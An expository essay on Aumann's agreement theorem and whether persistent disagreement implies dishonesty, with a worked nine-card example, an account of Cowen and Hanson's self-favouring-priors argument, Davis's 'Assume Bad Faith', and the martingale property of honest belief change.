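# Whether persistent disagreement shows that someone is dishonest or irrational

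## The agreement theorem and what it leaves open

When two people have looked into the same question of fact, heard each other out, and still disagree, a third person may have to decide what to make of it. A judge may hear two expert witnesses who disagree, or a manager's two best engineers may differ over whether a part will fail. A body of work in the theory of knowledge suggests that reasonable people cannot agree to disagree, contrary to what everyday manners suggest. Some researchers have concluded from it that at least one party to such a dispute must be irrational or less than honest.

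That work begins with *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976), a four-page paper by Robert Aumann, a mathematician who later won the Nobel prize in economics. Aumann proved that, under certain conditions, two people cannot knowingly hold different opinions about the probability of an event, however different the evidence each has seen. The economists Tyler Cowen and Robin Hanson, whose argument Econlib has summarized, concluded from the theory that honest disagreement is impossible. The disagreements in question persist after the two sides exchange views, so that each side can predict in which direction the other's next statement will differ from its own.

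Anyone applying the theorem to a real dispute needs to know its exact conditions, because any conclusion about honesty or rationality depends on which of them hold.

### An example with nine cards

Liang (2022), in *Information and Learning in Economic Theory*, gives an example small enough to check by hand. The version below adds cards and renames the two agents Ann and Bob.

Someone draws one card from nine, numbered 1 to 9, each equally likely. A *state of the world* is a full description of one way things might be, so there are nine states, one for each card. Neither Ann nor Bob sees the card. Ann learns whether the number is in {1,2,3}, {4,5,6} or {7,8,9}, and Bob learns whether it is in {1,2,3,4}, {5,6,7,8} or {9}. A division of the states into non-overlapping groups like these is an *information partition*, and each group is a *cell*. Ann and Bob each know the other's partition, but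 neither is told which cell the other has received.

Aumann argued that this last assumption, though it may seem strong, does not make the theorem less general. If Ann is unsure what kind of report Bob gets, one can describe each state in more detail, including how information reaches them both.

The question is whether the card is a 3 or a 4. This corresponds to the event {3,4}, the set of states in which the answer is yes. An agent's *prior* is the set of probabilities she would assign before receiving any private information. Here both agents' priors give each card a probability of 1/9, so the event has a probability of 2/9. An agent's *posterior* is the set of probabilities she assigns after taking in her information. By Bayes' rule, her posterior probability for an event is the prior probability of the part of the event inside her cell, divided by the prior probability of the cell. Since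 the cards are equally likely, this is the number of cards in both the event and the cell, divided by the number of cards in the cell.

Suppose the card is in fact a 1. Ann holds {1,2,3}, where one card in three is a 3 or a 4, so she says 1/3. Bob holds {1,2,3,4}, where two cards in four qualify, so he says 1/2. Their opinions on other cards matter too:

| Card drawn | Ann's cell | Ann's posterior for {3,4} | Bob's cell | Bob's posterior for {3,4} |
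|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 or 3 | {1,2,3} | 1/3 | {1,2,3,4} | 1/2 |
| 4 | {4,5,6} | 1/3 | {1,2,3,4} | 1/2 |
| 5 or 6 | {4,5,6} | 1/3 | {5,6,7,8} | 0 |
| 7 or 8 | {7,8,9} | 0 | {5,6,7,8} | 0 |
| 9 | {7,8,9} | 0 | {9} | 0 |

Ann and Bob disagree, and neither has made a mistake. They also know that they disagree before either has spoken. Ann can work out Bob's opinion because he says 1/2 whether the card is 1, 2 or 3. Bob can work out hers because she says 1/3 on both {1,2,3} and {4,5,6}.

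The theorem requires more than knowing each other's opinions. The opinions must be *common knowledge*, meaning that everyone knows them, everyone knows that everyone knows them, and so on without end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) gives an example. Every student in a class may know that the instructor will be late but think that no other student knows. Once a student says so aloud, each student knows that the others know, and knows that they know that she knows. The students learn nothing new about the instructor from the announcement, but it changes what they can infer about one another.

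Ann and Bob's opinions are not common knowledge, because Bob does not know that Ann knows his. He cannot rule out that the card is a 4. If it were, Ann would know only that it was a 4, 5 or 6, and she could not tell whether Bob's probability was 1/2 or 0. Aumann's paper contains a four-state example where common knowledge fails in the same way.

Aumann found a way to identify common knowledge without checking an infinite chain link by link. Morris Friedell had already given a mathematical analysis in the late 1960s, and the philosopher David Lewis a philosophical one. Aumann's method starts at the true state, adds every state that Ann considers possible, then every state that Bob would consider possible in any of those, and keeps alternating between them until no new states appear. Liang pictures an ant that can walk along a cell and jump between the two agents' partitions at the same state.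 Starting from card 1, the ant covers {1,2,3}, then {1,2,3,4}, then everything up to 6, then up to 8, then all nine cards. An event is common knowledge when it holds in every state the ant can reach. "Ann's posterior is 1/3" fails at 7, 8 and 9, and "Bob's posterior is 1/2" fails from 5 upward. Neither opinion is common knowledge, so the disagreement does not contradict the theorem.

### The theorem and its proof

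The agreement theorem assumes that two people have the same prior, that every cell of their partitions has a prior probability above zero, and that each person forms a posterior by Bayes' rule from her own cell. Then, for any event A, if it is common knowledge at the true state that the first person's posterior for A is *q* and the second person's is *r*, *q* = *r*.

Aumann apologized a little for publishing it, since the mathematics is trivial once the framework is in place. The proof goes like this.

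1. Let M be the set of states the ant can reach from the true state. Because the ant can always walk to the end of a cell, M consists of whole cells of Ann's partition. It also consists of whole cells of Bob's.
2. Ann's posterior is common knowledge, so it is *q* in every one of her cells inside M. For each such cell C, the prior probability of "A and C" is therefore *q* times the prior probability of C.
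3. Add these equations up over all her cells in M. The prior probability of "A and M" is *q* times the prior probability of M. In other words, *q* is the probability of A given M.
4. The same steps with Bob's cells show that *r* is the probability of A given M.
5. Both calculations use the same prior, so they give the same number.

*Agreeing to Disagree*, a literature survey by Bonanno and Nehring (1997), illustrates the adding-up step with the example of a detective. If she would arrest the butler whichever blood type the stain turned out to be, she can arrest him without having it tested. Likewise, if Ann's probability would be *q* whichever cell in M she was in, then *q* is the right probability for someone who knows only M.

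The nine-card example illustrates the mechanism, although the theorem does not apply to it. Ann's posterior is 1/3 on six cards and 0 on three, which averages to 2/9. Bob's is 1/2 on four cards and 0 on five, which also averages to 2/9. With a common prior, the two averages over M always match. Ann and Bob can differ at card 1 because their opinions vary across M, so gaps at other cards can offset the gap there. If their opinions were common knowledge, each would be constant across M and therefore equal to its average, so the two opinions would match.

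Two agents can agree in this sense without learning what their combined evidence shows. Liang gives an example with four equally likely states, where one agent can tell {1,2} from {3,4} and the other can tell {1,3} from {2,4}. The true state is 1, and the agents estimate the probability of the event {1,4}. Both say 1/2 in every state, so their opinions are common knowledge and equal, as the theorem requires. If they had shared their evidence, they would have known that the state was 1 and the event was certain. Agents can also move further from the truth as they reach agreement. In an example from Bonanno and Nehring, two scientists start out 75% confident in a false proposition, run different experiments, exchange estimates, and both settle at 78%.

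Strict common knowledge is an idealization, but the theorem weakens only gradually when people are merely fairly sure of each other's views. Pacuit and Yang (2025), in *Common p-Belief with Plausibility Measures*, restate a result of Monderer and Samet, later refined by Neeman, which replaces "knows" at every level with "gives a probability of at least *p*". Two people with a common prior can then differ by at most 1 − *p*, so at *p* = 0.95 their opinions lie within five percentage points of each other. Doubts about who knows what can therefore account for a gap between 10% and 90% only if the doubt is large at some level.

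### Reading the theorem backwards

Popular accounts tend to drop some of the conditions. White and Haghani (2025), in *Can Rational People Truly Disagree?*, introduce an interview with Aumann by describing a proof that "rational, truth-seeking people simply cannot 'agree to disagree'". If that were the whole theorem, a lasting disagreement would convict somebody of irrationality or of not seeking the truth. The actual theorem has more premises, and so there are more ways out. When two people go on stating different probabilities, at least one of these must be the case:

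1. They mean different propositions.
2. Their opinions are not common knowledge.
3. Their priors differ.
4. At least one of them does not update by Bayes' rule.
5. At least one of them does not report what she believes.

The theorem assumes common knowledge, a common prior and Bayesian updating. The other two items are needed to apply it to a real conversation, because the theorem relates two people's beliefs about one event and an observer hears only their words. The failure of any one item can produce a disagreement, as the card example illustrates.

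People can disagree because they understand a question differently. Suppose Ann and Bob have shared all their evidence and both know that the card is 1, 2 or 3. Ann says the probability is 1/3. Bob misheard the question as "is it a 2 or a 3?" and says 2/3. Both reasoned correctly about the question they understood, and wording it more carefully ends the dispute.

Opinions can fail to be common knowledge even among people who talk to each other. Aumann wrote that two people's posteriors become common knowledge if they tell each other what those posteriors are "and trust each other". If Bob merely suspects that Ann is exaggerating, her honest statement no longer makes her opinion common knowledge, and they can keep disagreeing although both have told the truth. Aaronson (2015) similarly points out in *Common Knowledge and Aumann's Agreement Theorem* that the theorem no longer applies when people's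 rationality and honesty are not common knowledge, even if they are in fact rational and honest.

Even when two people fully trust each other, exchanging opinions once may not be enough to produce agreement. In Aumann's example, two people start with a uniform prior about a coin's bias, meaning that they regard every possible bias as equally likely. Each tosses the coin privately, then states the probability that the next toss will be heads. If both know that each had one toss, and they say 2/3 and 1/3, they can infer one head and one tail and agree on 1/2. Now suppose neither knows how many tosses the other had. One has seen three heads and a tail, the other a head and three tails. They again say 2/3 and 1/3, but because a single toss would have led to the same opinions, each may be inclined to give more weight to her own observations. Both should revise their opinions somewhat, but they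 need not agree at once. People can therefore disagree honestly partway through an exchange. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis, in *We Can't Disagree Forever* (1982), proved that round-by-round exchange does end in agreement when there are finitely many states. With the nine cards, both Ann and Bob finish at 1/3.

A difference in priors, by contrast, can persist however long people talk. Suppose Ann and Bob again know that the card is 1, 2 or 3, but Bob started out, on no particular evidence, thinking a 3 twice as likely as each of the other two. He now gives a 3 a probability of 1/2, while Ann gives it 1/3. Both have updated correctly and shared everything they know, and neither can give the other a reason to change. Whether a reasonable person may have such a prior is disputed. The game theorist John Harsanyi held that people's probabilities should differ only because their information differs.

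A shared prior also doesn't guarantee agreement when people learn something to which it gave probability zero. The classical theorem assumes that this doesn't happen. In *Conditional Probability Spaces and the Structure of Agreement*, Yang and Brandenburger (2026) construct a case in which it does. Alice and Bob share a prior that puts all its weight on one state, but a different state is the true one. Alice can then give a proposition probability 1 while Bob gives it 0, and this can be common certainty between them. Two experts faced with something both had ruled out may be in roughly this position, because their shared prior doesn't determine what they should think next. Yang and Brandenburger recover agreement without a prior shared across the whole space of possibilities. One of their conditions is the local requirement that the two would hold the same probabilities wherever they had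 the same information.

Failures of updating range from the culpable to the barely avoidable. Aumann mentioned systematic biases of the kind that the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman had described, and passed on Tversky's suggestion that people may disregard information that is unpleasant or does not fit what they already think. The economist John Geanakoplos lists subtler lapses, one of which is that people often fail to notice when nothing happens. That lapse is enough to keep Ann and Bob disagreeing. If the card had been a 4, Ann would have learned this from Bob's "1/2" and become certain. Her saying 1/3 a second time is therefore evidence that the card is not a 4, and Bob should move to 1/3. If he misses that evidence, he stays at 1/2 for good. It would be harsh to call this dishonest, and most people would make the same mistake. Some lapses leave the theorem intact. Bonanno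 and Nehring report Dov Samet's result that agents who are sometimes unaware of their own ignorance still cannot agree to disagree.

The reports themselves may also be insincere. Lying, in the sense of asserting what one does not believe, is the obvious case, but a barrister pleading for a client or a teacher playing devil's advocate also says things she does not believe, and nobody who understands the role is deceived. Lies also need not produce disagreement. Suppose that, with card 1 on the table, Ann hears Bob's "1/2" and falsely replies that she is now certain. Bob will conclude that the card is a 4 and say that he is certain too. They then agree completely, although both statements are wrong.

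Only some of the five items are faults, and an observer can't use the theorem to tell which one is present. Aumann faced this problem when he considered whether actual disagreement is evidence against common priors. He observed that people who respect each other's opinions do disagree heartily, but noted that this evidence is inconclusive because they may still suspect each other of errors in working out their posteriors.

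A record of the conversation may not help much either. *Rational Dialogues* (Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis, 2023) proves that almost any finite list of probabilities stated in turn by two people could have come from two perfect Bayesians with a common prior. One speaker can repeat the same number for any number of rounds while the other repeats a different one, and there is still some set of states and some pair of partitions that makes every statement correct and leads to agreement afterwards. The proof places no limits on what the speakers might have learned, but in practice there are limits. Someone who knows how the nine cards work, for instance, knows that Bob has no good reason to stay at 1/2. Where the private evidence is unknown, the transcript alone rules out two such reasoners only if one speaker states a probability of exactly 0 or 1 and the other does not immediately agree.

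## The argument that lasting disagreement is dishonest

The agreement theorem does not identify the cause of any particular disagreement. Cowen and Hanson (2004), in *Are Disagreements Honest?*, tried to identify the usual cause of disagreements in general. Their conclusion is more guarded than the slogan that honest disagreement is impossible. They conclude, tentatively, that typical disagreements are dishonest in a special sense, which does not require anyone to lie. The argument goes like this:

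1. People disagree constantly and knowingly, which honest truth-seekers with a common prior would not do.
2. Relaxing the theorem's other conditions does not make room for disagreement on this scale, so the explanation must involve different priors.
3. The difference that fits best is that people have *self-favouring priors*: each starts out believing, without evidence, that she reasons better than others.
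4. People condemn self-favouring beliefs when they notice them in someone else.
5. People who disagree are therefore typically breaking a standard to which they hold others.

### From the facts of disagreement to different priors

Cowen and Hanson start from what they call stylized facts, some of which they admit may be wrong. Almost any two people can quickly find something to disagree about. Both believe they are honestly seeking the truth, and each can predict in which direction the other's next stated opinion will differ from their own last one. People often feel embarrassed when shown that they have contradicted themselves, but rarely when they disagree with a colleague. Clever people seem to disagree as much as anyone. People dismiss opponents as less able, yet do not defer to those who are demonstrably more able. Long discussions of politics, morality and religion often drive people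 further apart.

People also think well of themselves. In one survey that Cowen and Hanson cite, 94% of university professors thought they were better at their jobs than their average colleague. In another, almost half of the sociologists surveyed expected to become one of the top ten leaders in their field. Most of those sociologists must have been wrong, though the professors could conceivably have been right, since a few terrible colleagues can leave nearly everyone else above the mean.

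To explain why such facts are puzzling, Cowen and Hanson imagine two witnesses, John and Mary, who watch from nearby windows as a car speeds away. John thinks it is an old tan Ford, while Mary thinks it is a newer brown Chevy. Both know that first impressions can be mistaken. If Mary only wants to identify the car, she has no reason to give her impression extra weight just because it is hers. If she has perfect eyesight and John is nearsighted, both of them should give her impression more weight. If they don't know who sees better, they can pool what they know about that too, such as who wears glasses.

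Cowen and Hanson doubt that most people who disagree, as John and Mary do, are lying, because people usually have a strong impression that they believe what they say. This impression is better evidence about oneself than about others, since a liar would also report having it. They also doubt that people disagree because they don't know the theory, since people who have learned it still disagree, even with one another. Small doubts about whether the other person is sincere or heard correctly can explain only small differences of opinion.

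Cowen and Hanson use an analogy to answer the objection that bias seems a more natural explanation. A corporation with many irrational employees may still make rational official statements if the chief executive in charge of those statements seeks the truth, treats subordinates' reports as mere data and tries to correct for their biases. The corrections will often be wrong, but two companies run like this would not knowingly go on contradicting each other. Likewise, a person with many biases may have a "rational core" that can suspect bias in what the rest of her mind supplies. If John and Mary each had such a core, and both knew it, they should agree about the car. The analogy doesn't establish that anybody has a rational core, but it does mean that bias can sustain a disagreement only when no such core is in control. Cowen and Hanson end up thinking that this is usually the case.

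They treat differences in mood, style of analysis and recent thoughts in a similar way. A truth-seeker who does not know which frame of mind is most reliable would want to average over many. Mary's opinion is useful to John partly because she formed it in a different frame of mind.

The remaining possibility is that people have different priors, which sharing information does not remove. Cowen and Hanson do not try to settle whether it can be rational to hold different priors, because the question is too controversial. They ask instead which priors people themselves consider acceptable.

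### Self-favouring priors and indexical independence

People can form detailed opinions on far more topics than there are bits in human DNA, so they can't have been born with a separate prior for every dispute. Cowen and Hanson point out that a single inborn belief, that one reasons better than others, would be enough to cause disagreements on topic after topic. People's opinions depend partly on accidents, such as their mood or the way someone first framed the subject. Someone with this belief will trust the opinions that these accidents have given her and discount the ones they have given other people.

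Suppose John and Mary know that the car was either a Ford or a Chevy, see equally well, and have told each other everything they noticed. If nothing else favours either witness, each make should get a probability of 1/2. But if each thinks that his or her own impression has a 70% chance of being right, John will give the Ford 70% and Mary will give it 30%. The whole gap of 40 percentage points comes from each favouring his or her own impression, so talking more about the car will not close it.

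One objection to such priors is that they violate *indexical independence*, a principle Hanson proposed. An indexical fact is a fact about who, where or when one is, such as "I am John". Someone with amnesia might know a great deal about John and Mary without knowing which of them he is. John's chance of being right may depend on his experience, intelligence and education. But once John has accounted for all such features, indexical independence requires that his estimate of that chance not depend on whether he is John or Mary.

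John's prior fails this requirement. If he accepts that people generally flatter themselves, he can correctly predict that, had he been Mary, he would have thought Mary the better reasoner, as Mary does. The two agree about what each would believe in either position. But their answer to "who reasons better?" depends on which of them is answering, even when every fact about their abilities stays the same.

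Indexical independence still allows people to trust their own judgement when they have grounds for it. Mary can cite her good eyesight, for example, because John can take it into account as easily as she can. One can therefore test any reason someone gives for preferring her own judgement by asking whether it would also persuade a bystander.

In the interview *An Evening With The Philosophical Muser #9*, Aaronson recalled that this line of thought "completely rocked my world". He took it as an argument for common priors in general. Since Alice might have been born as Bob, the fact that she is Alice should affect her opinions only as any other information would. Cowen and Hanson don't decide which view of rational priors is correct. They present this argument alongside one of Hanson's about how people come to have their priors, and alongside the contrary view that priors, like preferences,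 are beyond criticism.

### What Cowen and Hanson mean by "dishonest"

Since few people have an opinion about indexical independence, Cowen and Hanson look at the criticisms people make. Their examples are a school administrator who favours his own son for an award, and a manager who relies on his own judgement in an important engineering decision although some of his subordinates seem better qualified. People who feel free to complain about such cases usually complain that the man sincerely believes something that suits him without sufficient reason, rather than that he is lying. Cowen and Hanson infer that most people uphold a standard that rules out self-favouring priors. They call a disagreement dishonest when it results mainly from people systematically violating the standards of rationality they profess and apply to others.

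Most people would probably call this hypocrisy. Whether someone is guilty of it depends on what she demands of others. Cowen and Hanson accept that she is not a hypocrite if she embraces self-favouring priors and stops criticizing others for having them.

The complaints may not reveal so general a standard. Critics of the administrator may object only to an interested party making the decision. They could still think it reasonable to trust their own judgement somewhat more than a stranger's when they have nothing to gain. The argument also concerns people in general. To show that a particular engineer is dishonest in this sense, one would have to show that she both favours her own judgement without evidence and faults others for doing the same.

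If people disapprove of self-favouring priors, they need some way of not noticing their own, and Cowen and Hanson think self-deception provides it. A salesman is more persuasive if he thinks he likes his product for its features and not because it is his. Scientists who are unreasonably optimistic about their projects may work harder on them. The fault is also easy to deny, because either side of a disagreement can always blame the other, whereas a contradiction is hard to dispute once someone has pointed it out. For example, if Mary asks John why he thinks so highly of himself, he will mention a project that went well.

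Academics who accept that disagreement is irrational still disagree, which suggests to Cowen and Hanson that most people fundamentally accept not being truth-seekers. A kinder explanation is that someone may sincerely want the truth and suspect that she is biased, but not know in which direction to correct herself. Cowen and Hanson's own closing advice supports this explanation. Nobody can agree with everyone when other people disagree among themselves, there are many ways to define a middle position, and Cowen and Hanson admit that they have no general recipe for doing better.

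### How many honest truth-seekers there could be

Cowen and Hanson call a person *meta-rational* if she is an honest truth-seeker who forms her opinions as if she understood the theory of disagreement and keeps to the standards that most people profess. Two meta-rational people who recognized each other as meta-rational would stop disagreeing dishonestly. They might still differ over values, or over the few factual matters on which they were born with different attitudes unrelated to self-flattery.

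If meta-rational people were common, many pairs of them should have had long conversations with each other. Let N be the number of people, f the fraction who are meta-rational, and C the number of long conversations each person has with randomly chosen others. Since every conversation takes two people, there are CN/2 conversations. The probability that both participants are meta-rational is f × f, so the expected number of such pairs is f²CN/2.

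If two billion people each have a hundred long two-person conversations, there are 100 billion conversations in total. If one person in ten thousand is meta-rational, both participants are meta-rational in one conversation out of every 100 million, which gives a thousand pairs. For academia, Cowen and Hanson assume two million people with a thousand long conversations each, and the same fraction gives ten pairs. The table adds two larger fractions for comparison.

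| Fraction who are meta-rational | Expected pairs among two billion people | Expected pairs among two million academics |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 10,000,000 | 100,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 100,000 | 1,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 | 10 |

Cowen and Hanson say they know of no pairs of people who almost never disagree about facts, except perhaps in cult-like or fan-like relationships, where the agreement has another obvious explanation. They conclude that either only a tiny fraction of people are meta-rational, or meta-rational people cannot tell who else is.

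The absence of known pairs is good evidence against the largest fraction in the table but poor evidence against the smallest. A thousand pairs contain at most 2,000 people, or one in a million of the population, so hardly anyone would have met any of them. A hundred thousand pairs of academics would be harder to miss, although onlookers could easily overlook two people who settle their differences quickly.

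The formula also assumes that two meta-rational people will recognize each other whenever they have a long conversation. If they succeed only one time in a hundred, the thousand pairs become ten. If they never succeed, the absence of pairs is no evidence of how many meta-rational people there are. Cowen and Hanson expect them to succeed because an honest truth-seeker's changes of opinion should be unpredictable, unlike most people's. But *Rational Dialogues* (Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis, 2023) proves that almost any finite exchange of probabilities could come from two perfect reasoners, so someone who looks stubborn may just have strong private evidence.

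Two truth-seekers may also fail to recognize each other when they first meet. Because most people are biased, each has good reason to assume that the other is too, and to discount the other's opinions. If both do this, each will look biased to the other. Cowen and Hanson say that meta-rational people could find each other if they respond to strangers differently from everyone else, but they don't show that meta-rational people do this.

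Another assumption, that people talk to others at random, makes the estimate too low if anything. Meta-rational people who could find each other and preferred each other's company would form far more pairs.

Finally, the formula divides people into those who are always meta-rational and those who never are. Cowen and Hanson also mention the possibility that most people have a truth-seeking core that is in control only rarely and unpredictably. Their estimate can't show which is true, but someone judging a particular dispute would need to know, since two engineers who are partisan about politics may still be honest about whether a part will fail.

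### Davis's version

Zack Davis's *Assume Bad Faith*, published on the forum LessWrong on 25 August 2023, makes a related argument without relying on the standards that people profess. LessWrong also lists an earlier essay by Davis on the meaning of lying, dated 14 October 2019, and a follow-up dated 27 January 2026.

Davis claims that when two people seem to disagree persistently about a fact while both honestly seeking the truth, the appearance is "probably just fake". Honest disagreements end so quickly that people barely notice them. If one friend thinks a concert is on Thursday and the other has just read on the website that it is on Friday, the first friend changes her mind at once. If two equally good students get different answers to a physics problem, each immediately loses confidence in his own. The disagreements people care about seldom go like this, so Davis infers that they usually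 involve something other than a wish for the right answer.

In one of Davis's examples, a factory owner wants to build on neighbouring wetlands and an environmentalist wants to stop him. The commission that will decide has a duty to protect birds but not wetlands, so the two argue about whether a gas from the factory harms birds, each citing the latest science. Their real quarrel is over the land, and they would probably keep arguing about the gas whatever its effects were.

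In the follow-up essay, Davis counts a disagreement as dishonest if at least one party behaves as if they had a goal other than getting to the truth. That party need not be lying, or even be aware of the goal. Davis had already defended disregarding motive in 2023, arguing that if someone says a green apple is red, a listener who believes him ends up with the same false belief whether he lied or was wearing rose-coloured glasses.

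Davis's definition of dishonesty applies to different people than Cowen and Hanson's. A man who readily admits that he trusts himself above everyone else, and lets others do the same, is honest by Cowen and Hanson's standard but may well be dishonest by Davis's, because he behaves as if he wanted his own opinion to win.

Davis is too quick to infer hidden motives from the fact that a disagreement persists. The concert-goers can check a website, and the students can compare their calculations line by line. Many disputes have no such check and would continue even between people who wanted only the truth. One LessWrong reader, reviewing *Assume Bad Faith*, agreed that many disagreements are hidden conflicts but thought that a non-trivial share come from different priors.

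A single disagreement also isn't enough to show that someone behaves *as if* she had another goal. If an engineer errs once in a direction that suits her, it might be an accident. She would have to err that way repeatedly.

### Whether people could do what the theorem describes

Both versions of the argument treat lasting disagreement as a sign that something has gone wrong. Critics object that the theorem describes an end state, in which opinions are already common knowledge, and not a procedure for reaching it. According to LessWrong, interest in this kind of agreement has waned on the forum, perhaps because people have too much background information to exchange.

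Aaronson once had a similar suspicion, and told The Philosophical Muser that he had set out to prove the necessary conversation would be very long but found that it need not be. Suppose two people with a common prior want a probability of at least 1 − δ of ending up within ε of each other. They need at most on the order of 1/(δε²) messages, however much each of them knows. For a 90% chance of coming within ten percentage points, that is about a thousand messages, and Aaronson expects far fewer would be enough in practice.

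This result assumes that both people have unlimited computing power. Ann and Bob could work out what each other's statements implied because they had only nine cards to consider. Real people would have to do the same for everything the other person might know, so they may be unable to follow the procedure even though it requires few messages.

Cowen and Hanson give a partial answer, citing a theorem of Hanson's about people who cannot calculate perfectly but who make a few simple calculations and try to get as close as they can to what a perfect Bayesian would believe. Such people can agree to disagree about a matter of fact only if they would also agree to disagree about something on which private information has no bearing, such as the thousandth digit of π. Differences in information therefore do not justify their disagreement. They may still make mistakes in calculation, but neither has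 reason to think that the mistakes are mostly the other's. Limited brainpower can thus explain why John and Mary do not arrive at exactly the same probability, but it does much less to explain why each keeps favouring his or her own first impression.

### Whether dishonesty requires intent

Another objection concerns the meaning of "bad faith". The LessWrong essay *bad faith means intentionally misrepresenting your beliefs* argues that nobody can act in bad faith by accident. Its author explains in the comments that a negotiator who announces that she will not compromise, and then doesn't, has not negotiated in bad faith. She would be negotiating in bad faith if she falsely claimed to be open to compromise. By the same reasoning, a debater who is unwilling to change her mind acts in bad faith only if she has said that she is willing.

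Some commenters thought this too narrow. One described a Christian whose church has taught her to call a vivid dream a "witness" of the Holy Spirit. She means no harm, but outsiders will think she saw more than she did. The commenter considered this bad faith and thought the intention came from the church. The essay's author replied that intentions belong to people, not to their social surroundings, although whoever taught her to speak that way might be acting in bad faith. Another commenter doubted that even ordinary liars set out to misrepresent their beliefs. A child who denies taking a cookie just wants people to believe him, and he would say the same if he were innocent. He is still lying, though, because he knows he took it.

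In the comments on the same essay, Davis conceded that it was right about standard usage, from which Davis had deliberately departed. Davis thought that much of what people usually consider unintentional should count as intentional in a functional sense, and that the standard meaning builds in confusions about human psychology.

The two sides are largely answering different questions. Davis's definition helps a listener decide how far to rely on what someone says, while the ordinary definition helps the listener decide whether to blame the speaker. The danger is that someone will be shown to be dishonest in Davis's wide sense and then punished as if he were dishonest in the narrower, ordinary sense. If an expert witness's opinions always favour whoever is paying her, a judge has good reason to discount them, but that alone doesn't give him good reason to think she said anything she didn't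 believe.

### Four separate charges

Calling a disagreement dishonest can mean several things, and a person may be guilty of only one of them. This could be true, for example, of an engineer who wrongly insists that a part will hold, despite a colleague's objections.

| Charge | What it means | How it might apply to the engineer |
|---|---|---|
| Lying | Asserting what one does not believe | She expects the part to fail |
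| Self-deception | Believing something because one would like it to be true, and hiding this from oneself | She designed the part, and sincerely finds a fault in every test that it failed |
| Faulty reasoning | Making a mistake that does not depend on what one would like to be true | She counts two reports of the same test as two tests |
| A hidden goal | Steering the discussion towards an undisclosed aim other than the truth | She wants to keep the supplier, and mentions only the tests that the part passed |

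The engineer with a hidden goal may not be lying. Every test she mentions may have taken place, and she may even believe that the part will hold. People can also lie without a hidden goal. An engineer who is rightly convinced that a part is dangerous might invent a failed test because she thinks nothing else will persuade her manager.

The right response also depends on whether the charge is error, bias or lying. Someone who has counted a test twice can correct the mistake once a colleague points it out. Davis expects that a merely biased person will often give in to a good enough counterargument, while a conscious liar will keep lying until someone catches her in front of people with power over her. The difference between bias and deception therefore matters for deciding whether to keep arguing, even though Davis considers it unimportant for deciding how much to believe. When a hidden goal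 seems likely, Davis recommends suggesting a specific motive rather than making a general accusation of bad faith. The engineer can do little to refute a general charge of bad faith, but if her colleague asks whether she is trying to protect the supplier's contract, she can give him an answer that he can check.

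## Checking whether honest exchange should have ended the disagreement

Before asking anyone about a hidden motive, an observer should check whether the two sides have talked enough for honest people to have agreed. Two engineers who have each given one opinion may just need to keep talking. The theory gives some idea of how long an honest exchange can take and how it should proceed.

### Taking turns until agreement

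In the exchange that Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis studied in 1982, two people with a common prior take turns stating their probability for the same event. Each revises after hearing the other's number, but they never mention their evidence.

Suppose Ann and Bob do this with the nine cards. The card is a 1, the question is still whether it is a 3 or a 4, and Ann speaks first. An onlooker who knows how the cards work but has no private information can track which cards are still possible.

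| Turn | Speaker | Probability stated | Cards ruled out | Cards still possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ann | 1/3 | 7, 8 and 9, where she would have said 0 | 1 to 6 |
| 2 | Bob | 1/2 | 5 and 6, where he would have said 0 | 1 to 4 |
| 3 | Ann | 1/3 | 4, where she would have said 1 | 1 to 3 |
| 4 | Bob | 1/3 | None | 1 to 3 |

On the third turn Ann repeats her first number because she already knew that Bob would say 1/2, so hearing it taught her nothing. An impatient listener might think that she has ignored him, but a person who repeats herself is being stubborn only if what she has just heard should have changed her mind. Bob still learns from her repetition that the card is not a 4.

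The conversation has to end. If Ann's statement rules out no cards, she would have given the same number whichever of the remaining cards it was, so her number is the right probability for someone who knows only which cards remain. If Bob's next statement rules out no cards either, the same is true of his number, and the two numbers are equal. So until they agree, at least one of every two successive statements must rule out a card. With nine cards, they can't disagree for more than 16 statements.

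Real evidence involves far more than nine possibilities, so two perfect reasoners may repeat conflicting numbers for many turns before they agree. Their numbers may also change after they match. In *Rational Dialogues*, Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis describe two people who each say 1/4 twice and then settle on 3/4. Each time one of them repeated 1/4, the other could rule out some situations in which the speaker would have been certain.

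Such cases are unusual. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis also proved that for almost every prior, the two people reach in one step the opinion they would have formed by pooling their evidence. Different evidence usually leads to different exact probabilities, so a perfect reasoner can infer the speaker's evidence from the number. Ann and Bob need longer because many of their cards are equally likely, so different evidence often leads to the same number. Rounding to "about a third" causes the same problem.

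### Why honest changes of opinion are unpredictable

Nobody can convict two people on the length of their stalemate alone, so it helps to look at how their opinions move. Consider Bob just before Ann speaks for the second time. He knows that the card is a 1, 2, 3 or 4, and he gives the event a probability of 1/2. There is a 3/4 chance that the card is one of the first three, in which case Ann will say 1/3 and he will come down to 1/3. There is a 1/4 chance that it is a 4, in which case she will say that she is certain and he will go up to 1. The average of his possible future opinions is

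3/4 × 1/3 + 1/4 × 1 = 1/2,

which is the opinion he already holds.

This is an instance of the *martingale property*: a Bayesian's expected future belief equals her present belief. It holds because new information only divides the situations she already considers possible into smaller groups. Her present probability is the average of the probabilities she would have in each group, weighted by how likely each group is. This average is the same however the information divides the situations. If Bob expected to end up at 40% on average, he should already be at 40%. The philosopher Kevin Dorst, however, argues that predictable changes of opinion can sometimes be rational.

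The property is about the average change. Bob is three times as likely to lower his estimate as to raise it, but he would lower it by only 1/6 and raise it by 1/2, so the average change is zero. Someone who counted only how often he moved each way would wrongly conclude that he was biased.

*Disagreement is unpredictable* (Hanson, 2002) proves a similar result about two people. If they have a common prior, neither can publicly predict the direction in which the other's next opinion will, on average, differ from her own.

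Aaronson's *The Complexity of Agreement* gives an example in which Bob thinks there is a 5% chance that someone will build a useful quantum computer by 2050, and Alice replies that she thinks it is 90%. In real life, Alice might expect Bob to go up to 10% or 15% out of respect for her. But if they are honest Bayesians with a common prior, she should expect his next estimate to average 90%. It may be 85% or 95%, depending on what else he knows.

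To see why, imagine an onlooker who shares their prior but has heard only the conversation. Alice and Bob each know everything the onlooker knows and more. So once Alice has said 90%, the onlooker should think 90% too, and by the martingale property must expect Bob's opinion to average 90%.

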